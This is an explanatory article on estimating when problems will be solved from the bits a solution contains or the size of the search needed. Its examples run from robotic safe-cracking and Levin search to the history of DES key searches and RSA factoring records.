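# Forecasting when technical problems will be solved from their informational complexity

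## What does it mean to forecast a solution from its information content?

Some forecasts of technical breakthroughs start from an estimate of how much information a solution contains, or how many possibilities someone must search to find it. The forecaster compares that amount with the pace at which people or machines can do the work, and derives a date. The unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. The informational complexity of a solution is the number of bits needed to specify it, or to pick it out from the possible candidates. No established discipline is devoted to such forecasts. Cryptographers reason this way about how long a key will stay secure, game researchers have done so about chess and Go, and Alan Turing's 1950 estimate for programming a machine to converse has the same form, but their purposes and methods differed.

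A combination lock is the simplest case. *Building a Safe Cracking Robot*, a tutorial on the website of the electronics company SparkFun, calculates how long it would take to open a cheap household safe with three discs and a hundred positions on the dial, which allow a million combinations. Resetting the dial and entering three numbers took about ten seconds, so a robot that tries every combination must open the safe within 115.74 days. This forecast can be made before the first attempt and requires only the number of combinations and the time needed to try each one.

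Then he looked for ways to shrink the count. The dial can be off by one position either way, so the robot can skip two numbers out of three. The last disc has only twelve notches, eleven of them decoys, and the true notch is slightly narrower than the rest. The table lists his figures and adds the bits, which are the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings.

| What the robot tries | Settings | Bits | Longest time |
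|---|---|---|---|
| Every position on every disc | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 115.74 days |
| Every third position | 35,937 | 15.1 | about 4 days |
| The same, with only the 12 notches on the last disc | 13,068 | 13.7 | 1.5 days |
| The same, with only the 4 narrowest notches | 4,356 | 12.1 | about 12 hours |
| The same, with only the narrowest notch | 1,089 | 10.1 | about 3 hours |

Every date in the last column comes from the number of bits of information still missing, a pace of one attempt every ten seconds, and the rule that each missing bit doubles the number of attempts. With *b* bits missing and *t* seconds per attempt, the longest possible search takes *t* × 2^*b* seconds, and the average search takes about half that.

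Making each attempt faster can shorten a search as much as learning part of the answer. Schneier on Security's *Robot Safecracking* (2017) describes how changing the order of attempts let the robot leave two discs in place and turn only the last one, which cut the time per attempt to at most four seconds. Going from ten seconds to four shortens the search as much as learning 1.3 bits of the combination.

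The connecting rule deserves more suspicion than the other two inputs, because the same number of bits can take seconds or months to obtain. In Claude Shannon's example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each symbol carries five bits, so a machine that sends *n* symbols a second has a capacity of 5*n* bits a second. Someone who knows the safe's combination can transmit it in four such symbols, while someone who doesn't may need up to a million attempts to find it. For *b* bits, time grows in proportion to *b* for copying and to 2^*b* for blind search. Applying the wrong rule will therefore cause a much larger forecasting error than misjudging the pace.

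Even for the safe, the calculation gives only a latest date. Schneier on Security's *Brute-Force Safecracking* (2011) describes another robot that needed a few hours for its exhaustive search, and points to a video in which the champion safecracker Jeff Sitar opens a similar safe by feel and sound in 5 minutes and 19 seconds. Sitar got information from the lock that the robot's builders had not counted on. The latest date also holds only if the answer is certain to be among the candidates, which few research problems guarantee.

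### Bits and entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With base 2, the unit is the bit. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and a decimal digit holds about 3.32 bits, so a six-digit safe combination holds about 19.9 bits.

That count assumes that every message is equally likely. For unequal probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, Shannon defined the entropy

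H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …),

which is the average information gained on learning the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since its result is seldom a surprise. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

Safe owners' choices are uneven, like the biased coin's flips. The cryptographer Matt Blaze reconstructed a partly censored 1993 US National Security Agency paper on this subject. His *Safecracking at the NSA* explains that mechanical tolerances and the rules for a "good" combination cut the nominal million combinations to 38,720 usable ones. Many users then picked a six-letter word and converted it to digits with a telephone keypad, which left only a few hundred likely combinations. An attacker could try them all by hand in under two hours.

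A single entropy figure can be misleading about how long a safe will take to open. Suppose that half of all owners use one of 586 words (the total of the agency's three word lists) and the other half choose at random among the 38,720 combinations. The entropy is then about 13 bits, the same as for some 9,000 equally likely combinations. But a burglar who tries the words first opens half of the safes within 586 attempts and may need tens of thousands for the rest, so almost none open after the number of attempts that the entropy suggests.

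### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is defined for a source of messages with known probabilities. An unsolved problem usually has no such source, because there is one proof or program to find and no record of how often it occurs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who granted that the probabilistic definition works for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that anyone could apply it to a novel. They add that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even though each message can be arbitrarily complex. Likewise, whether a conjecture is true or false is at most one bit of information, however long the proof is.

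The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that prints the object and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) begins with a row of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints it, and the only part of the program that grows with the row is the part that stores its length, which takes about 14 bits here. A short program can also generate any number of digits of π, even though they look patternless. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, however, almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. This is because there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

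Two properties of this measure limit what a forecaster can do with it.

A solution's measured complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another if a compiler comes first, and the compiler's length doesn't depend on the object. That constant becomes negligible for theorists, who study ever longer strings, but not for a forecaster with a single solution in mind. Grünwald and Vitányi concede that a statement giving one object one exact complexity "is not very meaningful", and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can in practice be arbitrarily large. The problem is worse if the solution has to be found by blind search, because each extra bit doubles the search time, so twenty extra bits make the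 search about a million times longer.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If one could, a second program could use it to go through the whole numbers in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The second program would consist of a fixed text plus the figure "one million", which takes about 40 bits in a suitable code. If the fixed text is a few thousand bits long, so is the whole program, yet it prints a number that by definition has no program shorter than a million bits. If the fixed text is longer, replacing one million with a large enough figure gives the same contradiction.

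We can still put an upper bound on an object's complexity, because the complexity is no greater than the length of any program that prints the object. A file compressor such as gzip gives such a bound with little computation, but the bound can be very loose. Zenil (2020) points out in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* that the popular compressors detect only statistical repetition. No one has found any in the digits of π, so a compressor treats them much like random digits and doesn't find the short program that generates them.

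Grünwald and Vitányi show that any sound system of axioms can prove only finitely many strings to be incompressible, although most strings are. So a forecaster can sometimes use a working example to put an upper bound on the number of bits a solution needs, but can hardly ever prove a lower bound. Anyone who argues that a breakthrough must be far off because its solution must be long needs another basis for that lower bound.

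### Length, search and data

A problem's "information content" can mean three different quantities, and confusing them leads to wrong forecasts. The *length* of the solution is how much someone must write down. The *size of the search* is how many candidates someone must try before finding the solution. The *amount of data* is how many observations of the world it takes to learn the solution.

A question from number theory shows how far length and search can come apart. In 1954 J. C. P. Miller and M. F. C. Woollett used the EDSAC computer at Cambridge to look for ways of writing small whole numbers as the sum of three cubes, where negative numbers are allowed. Some cases are trivial: 29 is 3³ + 1³ + 1³. For 42 nobody found an answer until Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, reported this one:

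(−80538738812075974)³ + 80435758145817515³ + 12602123297335631³ = 42.

The solution has 51 digits, or about 170 bits, which a teletype would send in 34 symbols. A computer can check it in an instant. Booker and Sutherland found it more than six decades after the first attempt, by improving the best known algorithm and running it on a grid of 500,000 volunteers' PCs.

<br>

The 170 bits overstate the size of the search. Trying every triple of 17-digit numbers would take about 10⁵¹ (roughly 2¹⁷⁰) attempts, which no computer could finish. The algorithm instead runs through possible values of the sum of two of the numbers and uses arithmetic constraints to narrow down the third. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the limit set on the smallest of the three numbers. For 42, the smallest number is about 1.26 × 10¹⁶, so the effective search was closer to 54 bits than to 170.

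A different method can also change the size of the search. To find another new representation of the number 3, Booker and Sutherland's approach called for several hundred core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), while Grantham and Walsh (2022), in *Representing integers as a sum of three cubes*, estimate about 137 for theirs. Search size therefore depends on both the problem and the method, and a forecaster who relies on the current figure assumes that nobody will find a better method.

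Luck also affects when a solution is found. Booker had earlier searched for answers for both 33 and 42, as he described in *Cracking the problem with 33* (2019). The search took about 23 core-years of computation over one month. It found an answer for 33 but none for 42, because he had limited the smallest number to 10¹⁶, just short of where the answer for 42 lay. A conjecture by the mathematician Roger Heath-Brown allows a rough forecast, since it gives the expected number of solutions up to any size. For 42, the expected number reaches one among four-digit numbers and 3.9 by 10¹⁵, but there are no solutions in that range. If solutions fall at random at the conjectured rate, the chance of finding none up to 10¹⁵ is about 2 per cent. Booker and Sutherland found that the conjecture fits the data very well on average over all the numbers up to 1,000, but it would still have given a badly wrong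 date for solving 42.

Kolmogorov complexity measures none of this. A program of a few lines can go through the triples in order, stop at the first whose cubes add up to 42, and print it. The same program would work if the answer had a thousand digits, and the answer would still have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the measure doesn't include running time. Zenil gives the converse case. Someone typing digits at random has one chance in 10²⁴⁰⁰ of producing the first 2,400 digits of π, whereas someone generating random programs has a far better chance, because a short program can print those digits. The size of a search therefore depends on whether one searches among answers or among procedures that produce answers. Levin search, which tries programs in an order that weighs length against running time, is one way to combine the two.

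The length of a question does not predict any of these quantities. *Algorithmic Problem Complexity* (Burgin, 2008) distinguishes the complexity of a problem's formulation from that of its solution. It cites the classification of finite simple groups, which takes a few sentences to state and more than ten thousand pages to solve. Its extreme case is the halting problem, which takes one sentence to state but cannot be solved, because no machine can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever stop.

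Data is a separate requirement. The sum-of-cubes problem needs no observations, because anyone can check a candidate by putting it into the equation. Opening the safe took both search and measurement. The builder used measurements to identify the true notch among twelve, which supplied 3.6 bits and made the search twelve times shorter. The true notch differed from the decoys by about five ticks of a motor encoder that counts 8,400 ticks to a turn, so he took repeated readings and replaced a loose coupling that made them noisy. The number of readings such a job takes depends on the noise and hardly at all on the length of the combination.

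Suppose that a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 per cent of the time, and someone wants to know which. The answer is one bit long and there are only two candidates, yet telling them apart with an error rate of one in twenty takes about 27,000 tosses. At one toss a day, that would take more than seventy years, so a forecast based on the length of the answer or the size of the search would be far too early. The time needed to solve problems of this type depends on how quickly observations come in, and faster computers do little to shorten it.

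### Neighbouring ideas

Computational complexity theory also concerns the difficulty of problems, but its central question is how the resources a problem requires grow with its size. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, distinguishes reasonable growth, like *n*², from unreasonable growth, like 2^*n*, where *n* is some measure of the problem's size. The class P contains, roughly, the problems that some algorithm can solve in a time bounded by a power of *n*. The class NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can *recognise* in such a time, even if finding them may be very hard. Aaronson gives Sudoku as an example. If the two classes were equal, any solution that could be checked efficiently could also be found efficiently, but nearly all theorists work on the assumption that they differ.

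None of this yields a date. A lock with *n* discs of a hundred positions has 100^*n* combinations, so the time for a blind search grows exponentially with *n* whether one attempt takes a microsecond or a year. Searching the three-disc safe takes a fixed amount of time, and the growth rate doesn't determine whether that is three hours or three centuries. Aaronson notes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^*n* steps, officially inefficient, would in practice be much faster than an "efficient" one taking *n*^10000. A forecaster needs to know how many steps the particular problem requires and how quickly they can be completed.

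Forecasting when a problem will be solved is easy to confuse with another predictive use of algorithmic information. *Algorithmic Information Forecastability* (Amigo, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, 2023) uses Kolmogorov complexity to study how far past data determine future data, for instance whether a series of zeros and ones follows a pattern that will continue.

The more familiar ways to forecast the date of a breakthrough are to survey experts and to extend a trend. A survey collects the dates that experts consider likely, but they need not give their reasons. A trend forecast extends past performance scores until they cross a chosen threshold, which works only if the score rises before the problem is solved. The robot at the safe has no such score, because the door is still shut after 900,000 failed attempts, just as it was after ten. An estimate from information content can give a date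 even without such a score, and it states each of its inputs so that others can challenge them. It usually still depends on a trend, because forecasting the pace of work over several years usually means extrapolating one, most often the growth in computing power.

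## How is a number of bits turned into a date?

Forecasters use two rules to convert an amount of information into a length of time. One, the writing rule, applies when people produce a solution piece by piece and know at each point what to write next. The time needed is the length of the solution divided by the rate of production. If a program requires a million lines and fifty programmers each finish twenty lines a working day, they finish a thousand lines a day in total and need a thousand working days, or about four years. The rate must allow for testing and rewriting, since a line counts only once it works.

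The search rule, which gave the dates for the safe, applies when searchers can't tell a good beginning from a bad one and have to test complete candidates. A machine that performs *s* steps a second and needs *t* steps per test takes at most *t* × 2^*b* ÷ *s* seconds to find *b* missing bits.

Few projects fit either rule exactly, because programmers get stuck and people who search usually have some idea where to look. Levin search and conceptual jump size, two concepts from theoretical computer science, extend the search rule to candidates that differ in how plausible they are and how long they take to test.

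### Levin search

When the candidates are programs, some finish at once, some run for a long time, and some never stop. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can identify in advance which ones will never stop. Someone who runs each program to its end before starting the next may therefore get stuck on the first endless loop.

The mathematician Leonid Levin published a way around this in 1973. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the procedure as follows.

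1. Assign every program a probability. In the simplest version a program of *l* bits gets 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves it.
2. Set a limit *T* on the total running time, starting with one step.
3. Run each program for at most its probability times *T*, and check its output.
4. If no output solves the problem, double *T* and return to step 3.

The shares never add up to more than one if no program is the beginning of another. Take the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. Suppose 110 solves the problem in five steps. When *T* is 32, it gets only four steps, but when *T* is 64, it gets eight and succeeds. In general, the search finds a program of length *l* that needs *t* steps once *T* reaches *t* × 2^*l*.

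Doubling the limit can overshoot *t* × 2^*l* by a factor of nearly two. If the machine also restarts every program in each round, the earlier rounds can add as much again, so the total stays below four times *t* × 2^*l*. This adds at most two bits to the forecaster's estimate.

Levin search works even if nobody knows *l* or *t*, because the limit keeps doubling until some program succeeds. Forecasting how long the search will take requires both numbers, but for an unsolved problem they are properties of a program that no one has seen.

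Schmidhuber explains that Levin search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program for a class of problems, however large the problem gets. The constant is one divided by the program's probability. Theorists who study ever larger problems can ignore it, but for a program of 100 bits it is about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber remarks that one may view such guarantees as academic exercises.

### Conceptual jump size

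Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, had been using a similar estimate of search cost before he met Levin. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), which draws largely on a workshop talk he gave in 1984, derives the best order of testing from the example of a gambling house where all bets have the same prize but differ in price and chance of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should take the bets in order, starting with the highest chance of winning per dollar. If one bet costs $1 and wins one time in ten, and another costs $6 and wins three times in ten, the gambler should start with the $1 bet, because the expected spending is then $6.40 instead of $6.70.

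If the searcher is using up computing time rather than dollars, it should test candidates in order of increasing *t*/*p*, where *t* is the time needed to generate and test a candidate and *p* is the probability assigned to it beforehand. For a program of *l* bits with *p* = 2^−*l*, *t*/*p* is the same *t* × 2^*l* as before. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff quotes her husband's account of naming *t*/*p* the "Conceptual Jump Size", by analogy with human problem solving. He used it as an upper bound on how long a machine would take to solve a given problem at a given point in its training.

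Prior knowledge enters through *p*. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a machine is given lines such as "35, 41, +: 76" and must find a rule that produces the last number. It builds rules from seven symbols, three for the inputs and four for arithmetic operations. If all seven are equally likely, the rule "first input, second input, add" has a probability of 1 in 343. After many examples, the machine has learned that nearly every rule starts with the first input and then the second, so only the operation is uncertain and the probability rises to about 1 in 7. Once it also learns that addition goes with the plus sign, the rule is almost certain. The missing bits fall from 8.4 to 2.8 and then to nearly zero, even though the computer and the rule are unchanged.

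However, a designer had to choose those seven symbols. *Gigamachine* (2017) recommends a language with as many suitable built-in operations as possible, because a system would need a lot of time to discover the missing ones. A forecast that counts only the machine's search therefore omits the designer's choices, which may account for most of the bits.

Solomonoff proposed to avoid large jumps by using a training sequence, an ordered series of problems in which each solution helps with the next. In his 1979 working notes, *LevinSearch79*, he hoped to keep each step to about ten further bits, or perhaps twenty. A ten-bit step takes about a thousand tests. He thought coding a large body of material all at once was much harder than coding its parts one after another. His later paper adds that the machine should spend about as long absorbing a solution as it spent finding it, by looking for a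 shorter description that covers the old and new solutions together. He gives the example of Newton's laws, which were much easier to find after Kepler had summarised the planetary observations than they would have been from the raw data.

Schmidhuber tried a version of this on an ordinary PC, with a program called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver that can reuse its earlier solutions. It first learned to produce a row of ones followed by equally many twos, which took about 0.3 days. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. It did this by searching for a short program that generates the moves, because the shortest solution for 30 discs has more than a billion moves, too many to find by searching through sequences of moves.

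This shows that the method can work, but under favourable conditions. Schmidhuber supplied built-in operations for loops and recursion (in which a procedure calls itself), as well as some specific to the tasks, and he set the first task to teach recursion. He could do so because he knew how to solve the puzzle. Nobody knows which easier problems lead up to an open research problem. Solomonoff listed the design of training sequences among the major difficulties of his plan, and admitted that he had not worked out how the machine would discover even linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data.

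### A worked example

A machine that performs 10¹² steps a second can complete a billion tests a second if each test takes 1,000 steps. At that rate, a jump of 40 bits takes at most 18 minutes, while a jump of 80 bits takes 38 million years. But if someone finds an intermediate result that divides the 80 bits into two jumps of 40, the machine can complete both in about 37 minutes. The table shows other ways to divide the 80 bits.

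| Jumps | Longest search |
|---|---|
| One of 80 bits | 38 million years |
| One of 60 and one of 20 | 36.5 years |
| One of 50 and one of 30 | 13 days |
| Two of 40 | 37 minutes |
| Four of 20 | 4 milliseconds |

The largest jump accounts for nearly all the time in each of the first three rows. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the largest jump, and the total amount of information hardly matters. If the jumps all have the same modest size, the time to find a solution is proportional to its length, as under the writing rule.

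An intermediate result shortens the search only if a test can confirm it. Someone who correctly guesses the first half of a well-designed cipher key can't tell that it is right, so they have to guess the whole key at once.

Suppose that nobody finds an intermediate result, but machines double in speed every two years. To finish the 80-bit search in one year of computing, the speed must rise by a factor of 38 million, which takes about 25 doublings, or 50 years. Starting today would help little, because a search that always ran on the newest machine would still take about 47 years, with half of the work done in the last two.

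So one well-placed intermediate result can immediately speed up a search by more than half a century of hardware progress would. In 1979, Solomonoff estimated that better machine design could make his searches about a thousand times faster. He expected computing power per dollar to double every three years, so he equated this speedup with thirty years of hardware progress. Ten bits of relevant knowledge would also make a search about a thousand times faster. In the search for three cubes that sum to 42, arithmetic insight saved far more, reducing the search from about 170 bits to about 54. Faster hardware alone would take 232 years to save the same 116 bits, assuming speed doubles every two years.

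Faster computers can also make it easier to teach a machine. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff observes that Moore's Law, the regular growth in computing power, has made training sequences much easier to write, because a faster machine can handle larger jumps between problems. Each doubling in speed allows a jump one bit larger.

### How errors in bits become errors in years

With steadily doubling speed, the waiting time is

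years = *d* × (*b* + log₂ *t* − log₂ *C*),

where *d* is the doubling time in years, *b* the number of missing bits, *t* the number of steps per test, and *C* the number of steps that today's machine can perform in the time set aside for the final search. In the example, *b* is 80, log₂ *t* is about 10 and log₂ *C* is about 64.8 for a year of computing. That leaves 25.2 doublings.

Each misjudged bit therefore moves the date by one doubling time. If the jump is really 70 bits, the wait is 30 years instead of the 50 the forecaster expected. At constant speed, the same mistake would make the wait 37,000 years instead of 38 million. Growing speed makes the date far less sensitive to errors in the number of bits.

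Errors in the other inputs can also be converted into bits. If each test takes a thousand times as many steps as expected, the solution arrives ten doubling times, or 20 years, later. Splitting the search among a thousand machines brings it 20 years earlier. Luck matters less, because the machines test so few of the candidates in the early years. If all candidates are equally likely and the search always runs on the newest machine, there is a 90 per cent chance of finding the solution in the last six or seven years of the 47.

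The search rule would give a fairly precise date if the number of bits were known exactly, but for most problems it isn't, and the date quickly becomes less precise as the jump gets larger. A 10 per cent error in an 80-bit jump is 8 bits, or 16 years. In a 1,000-bit jump, it is 100 bits, or 200 years. Even the choice of programming language can shift the date by this much.

The doubling time multiplies the whole bracket. In the example, a doubling every three years lengthens the wait from 50 years to 76, and one every eighteen months shortens it to 38. The formula also assumes that the doubling continues throughout. If it stops after 40 years and the search begins then, the 80-bit search will take another 36.5 years and an 85-bit search more than 1,100. Under continued doubling, the five extra bits would add only ten years.

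Under the writing rule, a tenfold error in length produces a tenfold error in duration. If the program in the first example needs ten million lines, the same fifty programmers take forty years to write it. If their output also doubled at regular intervals and the project lasted many doubling times, the tenfold increase in length would delay it by only about 3.3 doubling times. A tenfold error in the number of missing bits has a far larger effect in a blind search. If the forecaster counts 80 missing bits and there are 800, the forecast is too early by 720 doubling times of two years each, or 1,440 years.

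### Learning as a way to shorten the search

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025; revised version in *Entropy*, 2026) applies this theory to language models that reason in writing before they answer. It covers only problems with a checker that recognises a correct answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

The forecasting method starts from Levin's result that a universal solver exists. If the best specialised program for a task can be described in *l* bits, the universal solver takes at most 2^*l* times as long as that program, apart from a further constant for simulating one machine on another. The factor 2^*l* can be astronomically large.

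Achille and Soatto then extend the result to systems that act partly at random, as language models do. For such a system, the length of one successful attempt is a misleading measure of difficulty. Suppose a machine guesses the first 10 bits of a 40-bit key and tries every possibility for the other 30. A successful attempt takes about a thousandth of the time of a full search, but only about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. They therefore divide the length of an attempt by its probability, which gives the same result however much the machine guesses. This is essentially Solomonoff's *t*/*p*. When many solutions would work, their probabilities add up, so a thousand equally likely solutions make the problem about ten bits easier than if there were only one.

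Under Achille and Soatto's central theorem, the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up from learning equals the number of bits of information that past data share with the solution. Those data may allow a model to describe the path to a solution in fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search time, so a hint with ten useful bits makes the search 1,024 times faster. The theorem is closer to an accounting identity than to a discovery about how machines learn because, as Achille and Soatto point out, it follows by simple algebra once difficulty is defined as time divided by probability.

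The identity still gives how much a solver must learn to finish on time, which is the logarithm of the search time without learning minus the logarithm of the time available. For the 80-bit search and one year of computing, that is about 25 bits. This matches the number of hardware doublings in the worked example because each bit of relevant knowledge shortens the search by exactly as much as doubling the speed does.

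The number of bits that learning can save is also limited. If the past data and the new problem come independently from the same source, the limit is the length of the source's shortest description. A source that fits into a 50-bit program can never speed up a search by more than a factor of about 2⁵⁰, however much data it supplies. Past experience therefore saves most when its source is complex, contrary to the common intuition that regularity makes a world easy to learn. Achille and Soatto assume that human writing has no fixed limit, because the information that earlier text shares with later text seems to keep growing with the amount of text. They acknowledge that in practice the training data and the new tasks do not come from the same source, which seems especially likely for a breakthrough that depends on an idea nobody has written down.

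The theorem cannot be used to predict when an unsolved problem will be solved, because measuring how much information the data share with a solution requires having the solution. It is still relevant to forecasts based on trends. Achille and Soatto show that a solver with unlimited time need not learn anything, since it can try every candidate. Rising scores may therefore come from longer searches as well as better knowledge. Achille and Soatto argue that charts of accuracy against model size, which leave out the time spent, can mislead people who use them to predict progress.

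### Does research resemble such a search?

A rough count shows that human research can't be blind search. A researcher who tests one idea a minute for 2,000 hours a year over forty years tests 4.8 million ideas, which cover about 22 bits. A million such researchers who never repeat one another cover about 42 bits, barely enough to find eight characters of text on a 32-symbol teletype. A page of 2,000 characters holds 10,000 bits in the same code. Since researchers do write correct pages, they must get nearly all of those bits from what they already know and from signs of progress along the way.

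Basic Levin search ignores signs of progress and sets each program's share of the time by its length alone, even if the program has already reproduced most of the data correctly. Grace Solomonoff reports a proposal to give more time to programs that are doing well and less to those that seem stuck. Her husband claimed that Levin's method is close to optimal only when the search is blind. In his 1979 notes he wanted the results of earlier trials to guide later ones, but he had not yet formalised the idea. Achille and Soatto likewise note that people mix partial calculations, observations, backtracking and shortcuts. They maintain that no other method can be significantly faster than universal search, but this still allows another method to be faster by a constant factor, and a forecaster needs to know that factor.

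Single steps of research may fit the model better. At one idea a minute, a ten-bit step takes at most 17 hours and a twenty-bit step about nine working years, so Solomonoff's preferred range is roughly what one person could manage by trial and error. However, no one has measured the probabilities that researchers implicitly assign to ideas before trying them. Solomonoff was interested in how players of the video game Pac-Man improve slowly for a while and then suddenly do much better. He believed they had unconsciously found a new method. Grace Solomonoff adds that nobody yet knows how such a jump occurs.

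Machines that learn from training sequences have a related difficulty, because they learn what the trainer already knows. To learn what no one knows, a machine could run short searches on every available piece of data and build on the occasional regularity it finds. Grace Solomonoff's notes describe this procedure as likely to be very slow, partly because there are so many ways to cut the data into pieces.

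Forecasting is difficult because *p* depends on what the field knows when someone attempts the problem. Each published result can change *p*, sometimes by many bits at once. To date a breakthrough by its jump size, a forecaster would have to predict which intermediate results will come before it and when, and those results are also unsolved problems.

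## How well have such forecasts worked for ciphers and factoring?

Breaking a cipher by trying every key fits the search rule better than almost any other problem, because the key has a known length and each test takes the same time. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so an attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form needs at most 2^56 tests, or about 72 quadrillion.

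That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a machine with a million chips, each testing one key per microsecond. It would test all the keys in 20 hours, and they estimated it would cost about $20 million. They expected computing to become ten times cheaper every five years, so the same machine would cost about $200,000 by 1987.

The first public break came in June 1997, when volunteers pooling their computers over the Internet found a key after about three months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found another in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and would have needed nine days to test every possible key. Diffie and Hellman had forecast that a machine eleven times faster would be available for about the same cost in 1987, eleven years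 earlier.

The 1977 forecast for DES was right about the number of tests but overestimated how fast the price of a search would fall. Cryptanalysts did find attacks that take fewer steps, but these need enormous amounts of text encrypted with the same key, so trying all the keys remained the practical method. Multiplying each machine's price by the time it needs for a full search gives about 17 million dollar-days for the 1977 design and 2.3 million for the 1998 machine. That is a sevenfold fall in 21 years, whereas the assumed trend gives a 16,000-fold fall. Price estimates for unbuilt machines also tend to be too low. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener designed a $1 million machine that would try all the keys in seven hours, which makes a search about eight times cheaper than on the 1998 machine.

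### Why factoring is different

The RSA cryptosystem, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on a different problem, factoring. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor the product back into those primes can work out the private key. In 1991 the company RSA Laboratories began publishing such products as a challenge. The number in each product's name is its length, in decimal digits for some, such as RSA-250, and in bits for others, such as RSA-768, which has 232 digits.

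Each prime factor of RSA-768 is 384 bits long, so trying every possible factor would take up to about 2^384 attempts. *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus* (Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues, 2010) reports factoring the number with about 2^67 computer instructions.

One indirect way to factor a number *N* is to find two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. For example, when divided by 1207, 35² leaves 18 and 37² leaves 162. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 54². Since 35 × 37 leaves 88, 88² and 54² leave the same remainder. Their difference, (88 − 54) × (88 + 54) = 34 × 142, is therefore a multiple of 1207. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1207 is 17, which gives the factorization 1207 = 17 × 71.

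The trick works with 18 and 162 because both have only the small prime factors 2 and 3, so they combine easily into a square. Mathematicians call such numbers smooth. Sieving, the search for enough smooth numbers, takes most of the computing time. A large matrix calculation then finds a combination whose product is a square. Smaller numbers are more often smooth. The quadratic sieve, from the 1980s, searches among numbers with about half as many digits as *N*. The general number field sieve, from about 1990, uses more elaborate algebra to work with much smaller numbers. For RSA-768, Kleinjung and colleagues collected 64 billion sieving results and solved a matrix with 193 million rows.

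Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, lists run-time formulas for the main methods. Without their minor factors, they give these amounts of work for a 768-bit number with two equally long prime factors:

| Method | Steps, as a power of two |
|---|---|
| Trial division | 384 |
| Pollard's rho method (1975) | 192 |
| Quadratic sieve | 83 |
| Number field sieve | 76 |

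The amount of work depends on the method as well as the problem, as it does in the search for three cubes. Mathematicians have removed about 300 bits of work here, and nobody has proved that they can't remove more.

Even for a particular algorithm, the formula is a poor guide to the absolute amount of work. For RSA-768 it gives 2^76 steps, several hundred times more than the 2^67 instructions that Kleinjung and colleagues needed. The estimate is too high because it sets to zero an error term that vanishes only as the numbers grow to infinity. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, warns that doing this is dangerous and gives no credence to extrapolations far beyond 1024 bits. The formula works better for comparing numbers of similar size. Brent notes that, by the formula, the 155-digit RSA-155 should have been about 6.5 times as hard to factor as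 the 140-digit RSA-140, and that the actual ratio was about 4 because the later team had improved the method.

### Brent's formula

The number field sieve takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the available computing power doubles at regular intervals, the logarithm of the number of affordable steps rises by the same amount every year. The expression inside the outer brackets must then rise steadily too. Since ln *N* is proportional to *D*, the number of decimal digits, and the factor with the double logarithm changes slowly, Brent treated that factor as constant. That leaves the cube root of *D* growing in a straight line. He fitted the line to the records from 1964, when the largest factored number had 20 digits, to 1999, when it had 155, and obtained

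year = 13.24 × *D*^(1/3) + 1928.6.

Leaving out the slow factor makes little difference, since a line through the 1964 and 1999 records that keeps it moves the date for a 1024-bit number only from 2018 to about 2020. More importantly, the line treats the invention of new algorithms as part of a steady trend, because most of the records before the mid-1990s came from older ones. The number field sieve's formula adds about 23 bits of work between 155 and 309 digits, and Brent's line allows 18 years for this increase. Effective computing power would have to double every ten months, whereas Brent put the doubling time of circuit density at 18 months.

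*Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at LORIA, a French computer science laboratory, gives the exact dates of factoring records up to 2020. Cook (2026) reports the factoring of RSA-260 in *New RSA number factored*, and Ivezic (2026) reports the factoring of RSA-896 in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The table compares these dates with the formula.

| Number | Digits | Brent's formula | Actual date | Error |
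|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 174 | mid-2002 | December 2003 | 1.4 years too early |
| RSA-200 | 200 | January 2006 | May 2005 | 0.7 years too late |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | December 2009 | none |
| RSA-240 | 240 | late 2010 | December 2019 | 9 years too early |
| RSA-250 | 250 | January 2012 | February 2020 | 8 years too early |
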